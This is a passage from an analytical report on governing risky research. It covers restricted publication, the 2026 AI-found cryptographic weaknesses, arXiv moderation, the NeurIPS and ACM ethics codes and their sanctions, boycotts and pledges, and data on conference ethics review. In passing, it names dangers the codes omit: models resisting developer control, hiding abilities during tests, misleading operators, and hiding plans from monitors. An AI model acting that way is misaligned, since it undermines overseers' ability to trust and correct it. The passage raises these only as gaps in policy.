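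Scientific journals normally expect authors to share what readers need to check their results. *Science* had to relax that principle, but qualified people could still verify the paper. The arrangement answers two of the questions from 2012, about who sets the criteria and who applies them. It is less clear what happens if someone leaks the material. The organisation could cut off the leaker's access and perhaps sue, but the material would already be public.

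The authors also wanted the restrictions. A venue could make similar terms a condition of publication for reluctant authors, in line with the NeurIPS code's call for safeguards on risky models. But authors who find the terms too burdensome can publish elsewhere.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic described two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic gave details of both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and noted that neither affected any system in use.

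Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, have restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and then worked with it in "close consultation on what to disclose and when".

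In 1981 the cryptographers' societies had helped design the system under which authors consulted the NSA. In 2026 two companies and the government decided between them, and the companies' statement mentions no scientific society, journal or conference. A cryptography conference could not have refused the papers, because nobody had submitted any, and it had no power to demand them.

The companies have a good case for secrecy here. They say that newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Organisations can therefore protect themselves by switching to these standards, without knowing what the flaw is. But switching is slow. Both companies had planned to spend several years on it and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the solution exists but is difficult to spread, so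 publishing the attack now would help attackers first.

Secrecy still makes it harder for organisations to decide which of their systems to change first, because they do not know which algorithms are weak. Outsiders also have trouble judging how serious the threat is. The Rupture Brief (2026) reports that on December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both may be true if the danger is real but some way off, though only a small group can check.

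The companies do not expect to keep the secret forever. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests a third group could do the same. Secrecy has therefore given them some time, and how much that time helps depends on how quickly everyone else changes their encryption.

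### What preprints do to a refusal

A conference that rejects a paper for describing a dangerous method denies the authors a publication credit, but it doesn't keep the method from anyone, because they can still post a preprint. The rejection may even attract readers who are curious about a paper that reviewers considered too dangerous to publish.

Losing that line may still discourage a student from starting such a project, particularly if other conferences have the same rule. But a venue that wants to control the spread of information, and not only the reward for publishing, needs help from preprint servers.

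Some preprint servers offer limited screening. bioRxiv, the main one for biology, checks submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. arXiv, which carries most machine learning preprints, has volunteer moderators who look at papers before they go online, and it may decline any submission at its discretion. Its published grounds for declining papers cover scholarship, originality, format and tone, but not dangerous methods. Once a paper is public, arXiv considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to post it.

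arXiv has recently become much stricter about quality. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, as Gault (2026) recounts. It has also threatened a one-year suspension for authors who post unchecked output from a language model. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). A moderator can find that kind of evidence by reading the paper and looking up its references.

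On October 1, 2026, arXiv went further and limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while arXiv worked out how to deal with authors who use AI tools. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a small proportion of authors for taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time.

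Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth at the average rate of the previous two years, a little under 3% a month, would have produced about 41,500. The limit therefore made no visible difference to the total in its first month, though the figure might have been higher without it. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expected large collaborations to get around it by having their members take turns submitting.

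arXiv can enforce this rule easily in one sense, because software can count submissions and block the third. It can reach anyone who wants to post there, which in machine learning is nearly everyone who wants to be read. That makes a preprint server a more promising place to stop a dangerous paper than any single conference. But moderators who are struggling to pick out bad papers would also have to recognise dangerous ones, which may be excellent. A limit of two a month is no obstacle to a researcher with one such paper, and if arXiv did turn it away, the researcher could put it on a personal website that afternoon.

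## Codes of ethics, pledges and boycotts

A researcher who could post a dangerous method on a personal website may still decide not to, or may never start the project. Codes, pledges and boycotts are meant to influence that decision. A code of ethics sets out the duties of everyone a society or conference covers, whether or not they agree with all of it. A pledge binds only the people who sign it. In a boycott, people stop cooperating with a person or institution until it changes course. An appeal is different from all three. When more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government in July 2026 to support ways of pacing AI development, they promised nothing about their own work.

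### What the NeurIPS code forbids

NeurIPS adopted its code of ethics in April 2023. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (2023) that practical improvements to research, such as better documentation, can often minimise harm. Most of the code follows from that idea, so it has a lot of advice on doing research well and very little on which research to avoid.

The version in the 2026 handbook mixes duties of very different strength.

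| Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal; circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity |
| Required ("must") | Local minimum wages for crowd workers; respect for dataset licences |
| "Should not" | Surveillance that predicts gender, race, sexuality or other protected characteristics, or endangers anyone's well-being |
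| Strongly discouraged | Work that could help deny people rights such as privacy, speech, health, liberty or security |
| "Consider" or "communicate" | Foreseeable injuries and deaths, security flaws, discrimination, bias, environmental damage, and use for fraud, harassment or impersonation |

The ban on weapons research applies only when weapons are the "primary goal" of the work, and authors describe their own goals. Suppose a team improves the way drones follow a moving person and presents the work as a tool for search and rescue. An arms company may have funded it, but NeurIPS collects funding statements only after it accepts a paper, with the final version.

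The ban on work that facilitates illegal activity is too broad if read literally. It would exclude most papers on breaking into software, even though the same code includes instructions for authors on disclosing the flaws they find. Reviewers therefore have to read the ban narrowly, but the code gives no guidance on how narrowly. The discouragement is even broader, since almost any work on face recognition could help someone invade privacy.

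A request to "consider" a risk is hard to break, because an author who thinks about the risk and then goes ahead has complied. NeurIPS (2026) expects reviewers to judge submissions with the code in mind as well as on technical merit, but for such a request they can at most check whether the paper discusses the risk.

The code also gives authors conflicting guidance. They should put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, but they should also give outsiders access to what they need to examine a released model, including its code and trained parameters. Every submission should also include enough information to reproduce the results. The code has no rule for resolving this conflict, which the bird flu papers also raised in 2011.

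### The stated penalties

Under the handbook, NeurIPS can investigate a suspected breach at any time, even after the conference. It may revoke the paper's published status, inform sister conferences and the offender's home institution, remove the offender from the reviewing system, and impose sanctions at future conferences.

The wording of the ethics rule closely follows the handbook's rule on authors and reviewers who secretly cooperate to get good reviews, and still refers to informing the home institutions of "the colluding parties". But the collusion rule states what the penalty "is", including rejection of all the offender's papers under consideration, while the ethics rule only states what the penalty "may include" and does not mention the offender's other papers. On paper, punishment is therefore more certain for trading favourable reviews than for submitting a method for making missiles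 deadlier.

NeurIPS also has a stand-alone version of the code on its website that mentions only the right to reject work. An author who had read only that page could reasonably object to being reported to an employer. A conference that wants its penalties to withstand a legal challenge should at least list the same ones in every version of its code.

### Dangers the code does not name

The code's safety clause covers foreseeable ways a technology could "harm, injure or kill people", including through side effects and misuse, which is broad enough to include nearly any danger from AI. But the code does not name the risks that worry people most about highly capable systems, such as a model resisting its developers' control, hiding its abilities during tests, carrying out cyberattacks by itself or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Its deception clause covers people who use AI to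 deceive others, but not models that mislead the people running them.

The committee was aware of some of these problems. The code's reading list includes an overview of AI safety and an article on the misuse of drug-discovery software, but none of the code's duties refers to either.

General wording has an advantage because a list of dangers goes out of date. The American policy of July 2026 on risky biology also relies on researchers' judgment, but it requires them to put that judgment in writing and backs the requirement with the threat of lost funding. A machine learning reviewer with several papers to finish is more likely to look for the problems that are listed. A researcher who developed a method for hiding a model's plans from its monitors could truthfully report no surveillance, discrimination or weapons.

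Conferences also borrow from one another's codes. ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code. Authors are expected to make a reasonable effort to identify risks and are encouraged to propose ways of reducing them. *Ethics* (2026), from the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD, draws on the ICLR code and, through it, on an adaptation of the ACM code. Borrowing saves work and means that researchers meet similar expectations wherever they submit, but an omission in one code can easily end up in several.

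### ACM's code and its record of sanctions

ACM dates its first code of ethics to 1966 and last revised the code in 2018. The current version goes further than the NeurIPS code by calling for extraordinary care over risks in machine learning systems, and for developers to reassess a system often or not deploy it if nobody can reliably predict its future risks. The ACM code also covers all of a member's professional work, so a member who helps a company release a dangerous model could break the code without submitting a paper.

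Getting ACM to act on such a case would be difficult. Under the procedure in force in August 2022, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days of the violation, although the chair of the ethics committee could accept a late one. ACM aimed to finish its preliminary inquiry within six months. If the case went to a hearing, the Council or a panel of three had to decide whether a violation was more likely than not. The chair and ACM's chief executive could also decline a complaint if another organisation had "a more substantial interest" in it, or if a court or government investigator was already handling it. A serious accident involving AI would probably meet one of those conditions.

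The ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics has 21 members, who held dozens of meetings on complaints in a year when they had no budget for investigating them (Wolf, 2024, *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*). The committee did spend $5,000 exploring whether the ACM's code of ethics could apply to non-members.

ACM's published figures on sanctions leave out the code of ethics altogether. They cover its publication policies, which deal with matters such as plagiarism. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counts 376 complaints from fiscal year 2017 to 2025. By the time of the count, ACM had dismissed 95 without an investigation, decided 183 and upheld 115 of those. (Communications of the ACM reported about 100 such complaints a year in 2023, far more than the 36 that the update lists for that fiscal year, so the two presumably count differently.)

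ACM barred one conference organiser from all its venues for 25 years over a scheme in which organisers added citations of their own work to other people's papers, affecting more than 100 of them. A professor received a one-year ban for failing to check references that students had generated with AI. So ACM does punish people when it has good evidence, which in these cases was often in the text of a paper. None of the ten cases it describes involved harm from a technology.

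ACM usually keeps offenders' names private because it wants most of them to learn from the penalty and return to good standing, and because it has seen colleagues shun offenders well beyond the official penalty. This is humane, but it means that a researcher thinking of breaking the code of ethics usually has no public example of punishment to worry about.

### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers can refuse to work with a university, even though ACM cannot expel one. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for AI and defence research with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Local media reported that the centre would work on AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, began asking KAIST about it in early March.

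On April 4 more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, announced a boycott of KAIST in an open letter. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", according to Fortune (2018).

KAIST replied within hours that it had no such plans (TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*). Walsh said at first that the reply left "some questions unanswered", and he had been told of four weapons projects (Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*). By April 9 the signers had accepted the president's assurances and ended the boycott (Conn 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

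The signers of the KAIST boycott got what they asked for in five days. They succeeded partly because no committee had to approve the boycott, each signer could carry out the threat by declining an invitation, and KAIST depended on international collaboration.

It is much less clear whether the boycott changed any research. KAIST denied ever intending to build such weapons, so the signers may have stopped a project or only cleared up a misunderstanding. They asked for a promise but not for inspections, and people could disagree about whether a submarine that picks targets for a distant operator to approve is under "meaningful human control". When the signers resumed normal relations, they could see no more of the centre's work than before. A frontier developer would also be harder to pressure than KAIST, because it can hire the collaborators it needs and already employs many of the people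 best placed to boycott it.

### The promises of protein designers

In March 2024 a group of protein-design researchers published voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in their field. Protein-design software proposes new molecules with a chosen shape or function, which might become medicines or, if someone misuses the software, toxins. More than 90 scientists signed at first, and others joined later. The signers promised, among other things, to avoid research likely to cause overall harm and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

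The promise about DNA is unusually well chosen. A protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which usually starts with ordering DNA. The order also leaves an invoice, so a university could check whether its staff had kept the promise. "Overall harm" is harder to check because each signer decides what counts.

There is little evidence on whether signers have kept their commitments. The commitments included no inspections or penalties, and there appears to be no public audit of the signers' DNA orders. The lack of any known breach is weaker evidence of compliance here than it was for the recombinant DNA pause, because a biologist who used a careless supplier could publish the protein without revealing where the DNA came from. Journals could detect such breaches by asking authors where they bought their DNA.

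A signer could also keep the promise and still receive something dangerous. The Microsoft researchers whose restricted paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025 found that AI could redesign known toxins so that suppliers' screening software often missed them. The software's makers improved it, but it still missed some redesigned sequences. The scientists most likely to sign are also those who already buy from careful suppliers.

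### Whether codes change what people do

The most direct evidence comes from McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine starting a job as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

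Everyone then worked through 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on questions that real developers had posted online. Each had two possible actions and an "unsure" option. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% of those who had seen the code chose to stay late (41 of 49), as did 84% of those who had not (47 of 56). The researchers found no statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code and those who had not on any dilemma, for students or professionals.

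This is limited evidence against codes. The experiment compared groups of about 50 people, which by a standard calculation is enough to reliably detect only gaps of more than 25 percentage points. On a dilemma about the duty to report a problem, 71% of professionals who had seen the code picked the first option, against 59% of those who had not. That gap could be chance or a modest effect of the code. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, which may have reduced the difference between the groups. Finally, participants reported only what they intended to do, in a survey with no boss, deadline or penalty.

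McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code of ethics was present, and two that found no significant effect.

One dilemma in the study resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and lowered a car's pollution only during them. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal, and none of them would have written such software. Students who did not mention it were more willing to. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways too, but students might learn more from a well-known disaster than from a list of principles.

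In a much larger study, published in *Nature* in 2025, Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 papers from CVPR, the computer vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The researchers noted that papers often refer to people as "objects", which can hide what the work is for.

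The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and CVPR also grew enormously over those decades. Extracting data about people also includes harmless uses, such as helping a driverless car avoid pedestrians.

The study cannot show whether the NeurIPS code works, because its papers, dated 1990 to 2020, come from a different conference, CVPR, and the newest appeared more than two years before NeurIPS adopted the code. It provides slightly more evidence about the ACM code, which existed throughout the period and asks members to respect privacy. Surveillance research still grew, but CVPR is not an ACM conference, many of its authors may never have joined ACM, and nobody knows how much faster the work would have grown without a code.

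Defenders of codes can reply that both studies measured the wrong thing, because a code works slowly, through teaching. ACM's committee spends much of its time on teaching. It has published case studies and an advice column, helped to add ethics to model curricula, and persuaded other organisations to adopt the code, most recently the International Federation for Information Processing. Students who discuss such cases for years might learn something that a developer filling in a survey would not.

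Codes can also help people who object to their employer's conduct. Volkswagen engineers raised concerns with their managers but did not take them to the authorities. An engineer who can cite a code can present a refusal as a professional duty, which is harder to dismiss than a personal objection. ACM's procedure also bars members from retaliating against anyone who reports a suspected violation in good faith, but the employer is not a member and can still fire the engineer.

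This defence is plausible, but "slowly" can excuse any number of years without results. To support it, researchers could look for documented cases in which staff cited a code and a project changed. They could also follow graduates of courses that began teaching the code in different years, and compare the graduates' conduct at work with their stated intentions. A third test could use the surveillance study as a baseline. If the NeurIPS code matters, the share of surveillance-related papers there should fall after 2023 relative to similar conferences without such a code, and the fall should not come from the same researchers submitting that work elsewhere. This test will take time because patents can follow papers by several years, and conferences without a code are becoming harder to find.

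## How conference ethics review works and how often it rejects papers

The large machine learning conferences use ethics review to find papers that break their codes of ethics. Specialists assess how the research was conducted and what harm it might cause, separately from its technical merit. NeurIPS very rarely rejects a paper on ethical grounds. From 2020 to 2022, it rejected seven of 29,447 submissions for this reason, or about one in 4,200.

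### One paper's route through NeurIPS

Suppose a team submits a paper about a program that can copy anyone's voice from five seconds of recording. The team trained it on speech from public videos. Under the 2026 rules, they first complete the checklist, where they admit that fraudsters might use the program and that they did not ask the speakers for consent. Neither admission is likely to lead to rejection by itself. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about possible harms.

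The review form lists eight kinds of major concern, from research on human subjects to environmental impact. One reviewer, worried about impersonation, ticks "Deception and harassment". Under the form's instructions, reviewers who flag a paper should not also lower its score before the ethics review.

A reviewer who is certain of a problem can take it straight to the area chair. The handbook gives two examples, a paper on making autonomous weapons deadlier and a paper that fails to discuss the dual uses of its method. Authors who leave out that discussion may get a chance to revise or a rejection "with encouragement to submit to another conference".

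Once the voice paper is flagged, it goes to ethics reviewers, who in 2026 had two weeks in July to assess up to five papers each. NeurIPS asks them whether the concern is valid, whether the technical reviewers missed any others, and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk, though they don't have to eliminate it. An ethics reviewer might suggest releasing the program only to approved users. The authors can reply and promise changes, but they cannot upload a new version of the paper during this period.

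The area chair then weighs the ethics comments along with the technical reviews. The paper may be accepted without changes. NeurIPS has also accepted papers conditionally, with the acceptance taking effect only after someone checks the final version for the required changes. In an extreme case, the program chairs can reject the paper, however good the science is.

Outsiders would probably never learn that a paper had been flagged, because NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers. An ethics review becomes public only if the conference accepts the paper and its authors choose to release the review. Most of what is known about the process therefore comes from the organisers' own reports.

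### From an impact statement to a code

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the good and bad effects their work might have on society (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*). NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, though authors could write that the question did not apply if their work was very theoretical.

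Prunkl and colleagues doubted that researchers would find these statements easy to write. They described an experiment in which applicants for nanoscience grants had to list the risks of their projects. Most applicants named fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society.

NeurIPS also tried out ethics review in 2020, with one adviser and 22 ethics reviewers. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*, the conference's communications chair said that acceptance of a flagged paper would be "contingent on the positive assessment" of the ethics reviewers as well as the technical ones, which would give the ethics reviewers something close to a veto.

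The organisers made the impact statement optional in 2021 and added the checklist and a set of ethics guidelines. They released a draft of the code of ethics in 2022 and adopted the code in 2023. The number of ethics reviewers rose to 105 in 2021, 128 in 2022 and 396 in 2023.

As the group of ethics reviewers grew, it lost its say over which papers were accepted. *NeurIPS 2023 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Poland, Chen and Mackey, 2023) describes the ordinary technical review as the "sole decision making process", and the calls by Chen and Lakkaraju (2024) and by NeurIPS for 2026 repeat the rule. All three calls still allow the conference to reject a paper for a gross violation of the code. The rule makes one process responsible for acceptance, but nobody with special knowledge of the harm has to agree before a paper is published.

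### How many papers NeurIPS has rejected

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Conditionally accepted on ethical grounds | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics reviewers | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | Not reported | 2 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not reported | Not reported |

The 2022 and 2023 figures include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which the 2021 figures leave out. In 2021 that track had ten flagged papers and rejected one of them partly for ethical reasons. For 2022, the table follows NeurIPS (2023), but *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives different figures, which add up to 500 flagged papers.

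Ethical rejections at NeurIPS fell from four of the 13 papers sent to ethics reviewers in 2020 to one of 265 in 2021. Much of that fall comes from a change in which papers the reviewers saw. In 2020 they received only flagged papers with strong technical reviews, while in 2021 they received every flagged paper, including many that would have been rejected anyway. A fairer comparison counts only the 2021 papers that were otherwise acceptable. NeurIPS accepted 16% of the 265, or about 42, and rejected one on ethical grounds, so the rate was roughly one in 43, still far below four in 13.

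Outsiders cannot tell whether the 2020 committee was too strict. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, noted that the criteria for the four rejections were not visible. It accepted that some reasons, such as a biased dataset, could be legitimate, but warned against rejecting papers because reviewers dislike their research questions.

More is known about the later cases. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) explains that the chairs rejected the single 2021 paper because its authors could not realistically make the required changes before the final version was due. The two papers in 2022 also had problems that their authors could not fix in time, and NeurIPS invited them to revise and resubmit. None of the published explanations describes the research as too dangerous to publish.

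The counts also leave out papers rejected partly for ethical reasons in the ordinary review. The current review form lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a reason to give the lowest overall score. In 2021, 16% of flagged papers were accepted, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. But some reviewers had flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, such as poorly presented results, so the gap cannot measure the effect of ethical concerns.

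Comparable NeurIPS figures for 2024 to 2026 are hard to find, and the calls for ethics reviewers in 2024 and 2026 no longer include the number of papers rejected. ICLR is easier to track because it publishes all its submissions and reviews. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports 107 flagged ICLR submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The 2026 figure is 5% to 6% of that year's submissions, somewhat higher than the last rate NeurIPS reported.

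### Two committees, different flags

In 2021, NeurIPS tested the consistency of its reviewing by giving the same 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

If both committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 of a paper. The actual overlap was three papers, five times as many, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But both committees flagged only 3 of the 42 papers (7%) that at least one of them flagged. A paper that one committee flagged had about a one in seven chance of a flag from the other.

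With only three papers, one more or one fewer would noticeably change the result, but the rest of the 2021 data is consistent with it. Across the whole conference, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. The other reviewers of those papers either saw no serious problem or did not think it was their job to report one.

The ethics reviewers often disagreed as well. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two ethics reviewers assessed a paper, they disagreed about whether it had an ethical issue in about 26% of cases. Both found an issue in about 39%, and neither did in about 35%, which means both considered the flag a false alarm. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues had to check 115 main-track papers by hand because they had been flagged without a stated area of concern, and found no apparent problem in 103 of them.

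Reviewers also failed to flag some papers that they should have. Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched all submissions for the names of datasets whose creators had withdrawn them, and for topics such as face generation and surveillance. They found several papers that reviewers had missed. This kind of search applies the same criteria to every paper, which reviewers evidently do not, but it can find only dangers that the organisers already know to search for.

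Reviewers miss technical problems too. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, mention an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error inserted into a paper. Unlike a bad proof, which other researchers can correct later, the release of a dangerous method cannot be undone.

### What reviewers flag

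The main-track figures for 2021 and 2023 show which concerns came up most. Some papers raised more than one.

| Area of concern | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 83 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 63 |
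| Responsible research practice | 30 | 61 |
| Breach of the NeurIPS code | No such option | 53 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 39 |

The organisers pointed out that the number of papers flagged for bias rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023. Part of the increase probably comes from a change to the review form. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without naming an area or tick "I don't know", and 118 flags were of these two kinds. In 2023 they had to choose at least one specific area.

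None of these areas specifically covers the misuse of highly capable AI. A reviewer worried that a model could help someone write computer viruses would have had to choose between "privacy and security" (the 2021 form's example was consent) and "inappropriate applications" (its example was human rights). The exact number of flags for such misuse is therefore unknown.

The organisers' descriptions suggest it was small. Bengio and colleagues list the issues that came up most often. The closest to risky research are programs that generate realistic fake content, surveillance by face or voice, and attacks on deployed systems whose operators had not been properly warned. The others include crowd workers' pay, missing consent and poor documentation. Like the later code, the list omits dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

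That was less surprising in 2021 than it would be now, because models could do much less then. The 2026 form has a "Safety and security" option, an obvious choice for a worried reviewer, but it covers both a model that could help build a weapon and one that could make a delivery robot crash.

### How other conferences differ

In 2023, ICLR's five program chairs screened 190 flagged papers and sent only some to an ethics committee. Under ICLR's guidelines, they did not send papers on large language models with potential ethical biases if nobody had deployed the model and there was "no immediate harm". At least 20 papers received detailed review, and five had conditions attached. The conference accepted the rest after clarification or rejected them on technical merit, so it apparently rejected none for ethical reasons.

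Filtering papers by how immediate their risks are saves specialists' time, but it is a poor test for research on powerful systems. A paper can describe a dangerous capability years before anyone deploys it, and a warning would be most useful then.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for research on computers and human language, asks more of conference reviewers who raise a concern. They must give a written reason with each flag, and ethics chairs screen the flags before assigning anyone to read the paper. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complain that a "huge majority" of flags came with the reason left blank or filled in with something like "N/A". ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* for the 2025 conference set targets of screening flags within 48 hours and having at least 150 active ethics reviewers.

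ACL also sets an unusual threshold, asking its ethics reviewers to look for an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research on language. This protects authors from reviewers who dislike an entire branch of the field and makes decisions more predictable. But if the whole field adopts a dangerous practice, that practice becomes a current norm and no longer meets the threshold for concern.

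In 2021, reviewers for NAACL, the society's North American conference, flagged 156 papers across three tracks. The ethics chairs removed the mistaken flags and sent 113 papers to ethics reviewers. Thirty of those still had a chance of acceptance. The chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 with conditions and rejecting four, but others made the final decision.

NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that seven papers were conditionally accepted, of which six were later fully accepted and one was rejected. The program chairs did not say what happened to the four papers their colleagues wanted to reject. They concluded that a conference committee was the wrong body for ethics review. The committee saw studies too late to change them and lacked the expertise to judge questions such as a website's terms of service. The chairs wanted universities'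 institutional review boards and legal departments to do most of the checking.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a paper by researchers who had tested whether they could slip flaws into Linux, a widely used free operating system. They experimented on its volunteer maintainers without asking for consent. During peer review, the researchers were told to consult their review board, which decided that the work was not research on human subjects. The paper was withdrawn after an outcry. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, conclude that relying on a review board alone may not be enough.

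The symposium set up its own research ethics committee. In 2025, USENIX Security, another of the field's main conferences, went further and began requiring every submission to discuss ethics, with extra space to do so. Authors there must now address ethics even if no reviewer notices a problem. Their discussions can still be superficial. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that authors often mentioned board approval or the disclosure of flaws, but seldom weighed a project's harms against its benefits.

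Networking researchers have tried an option between acceptance and rejection. A 2015 study of internet censorship tested access to websites through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. After long debate, the SIGCOMM conference committee published the paper with a statement at the top describing the ethical controversy. Readers at least learned of the objection, which they would not have learned from a NeurIPS flag.

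ICML has the fewest ethics reviewers for its size, with 56 for 24,661 submissions in 2026. If its reviewers had flagged papers at the rate NeurIPS reported for 2023, and each flagged paper had received two ethics reviews, each ethics reviewer would have had about 33 papers, while NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to take five at most. ICML must therefore have flagged far fewer papers, assigned fewer reviews to each or given its volunteers a very heavy workload.

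### Teaching instead of policing

Organisers would object to judging ethics review by how many papers it rejects. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the 2021 reviews were "meant to be educational, not prohibitive" and that they wanted to prompt reflection. Even authors whose papers had no chance of acceptance received ethics reviews, so that they could use the advice in later work. The conference eventually accepted all eight papers that had conditions attached.

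NAACL's ethics chairs agreed that a punitive process would be counterproductive, because few papers are wholly ethical or unethical. Luccioni and colleagues preferred to build norms rather than penalise authors for important technical work. They also reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own ethics reviews. Companies and universities can review a project before it begins, so this influence could matter more than NeurIPS's own review of finished papers.

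This is a good defence of the process for most of the papers it handles. Someone who used a withdrawn dataset by mistake needs to be told, and a ban would achieve little more. The defence is much weaker for a team that knows exactly how attackers could use its method and has decided to publish anyway. That team has nothing to learn from an ethics reviewer, and the people who ran the process had said in advance that they did not aim to stop such teams from publishing.

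Education also depends on authors paying attention. In 2021 they replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, or 31%. Some who didn't reply may still have followed the advice. Many had papers that were heading for rejection on technical grounds, so they had little reason to answer.

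## Whether ethics review changes the research

Organisers who defend ethics review as education need it to change what authors write about their work, how they carry out projects already under way, or which projects they start. Several studies cover the writing, and one from September 2026 follows projects under way. There is very little evidence on whether review stops researchers from starting projects, which is the effect that would matter most for dangerous work.

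### What authors write about harm

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020, when it still required them. The average length was 169 words, and about 10% of papers in effect opted out, for instance by stating "Not applicable". A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words for positive effects and 3.6 for negative ones, though counting synonyms is a crude measure of balance. In a small survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statements.

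Some authors took the statement much more seriously. The longest one, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

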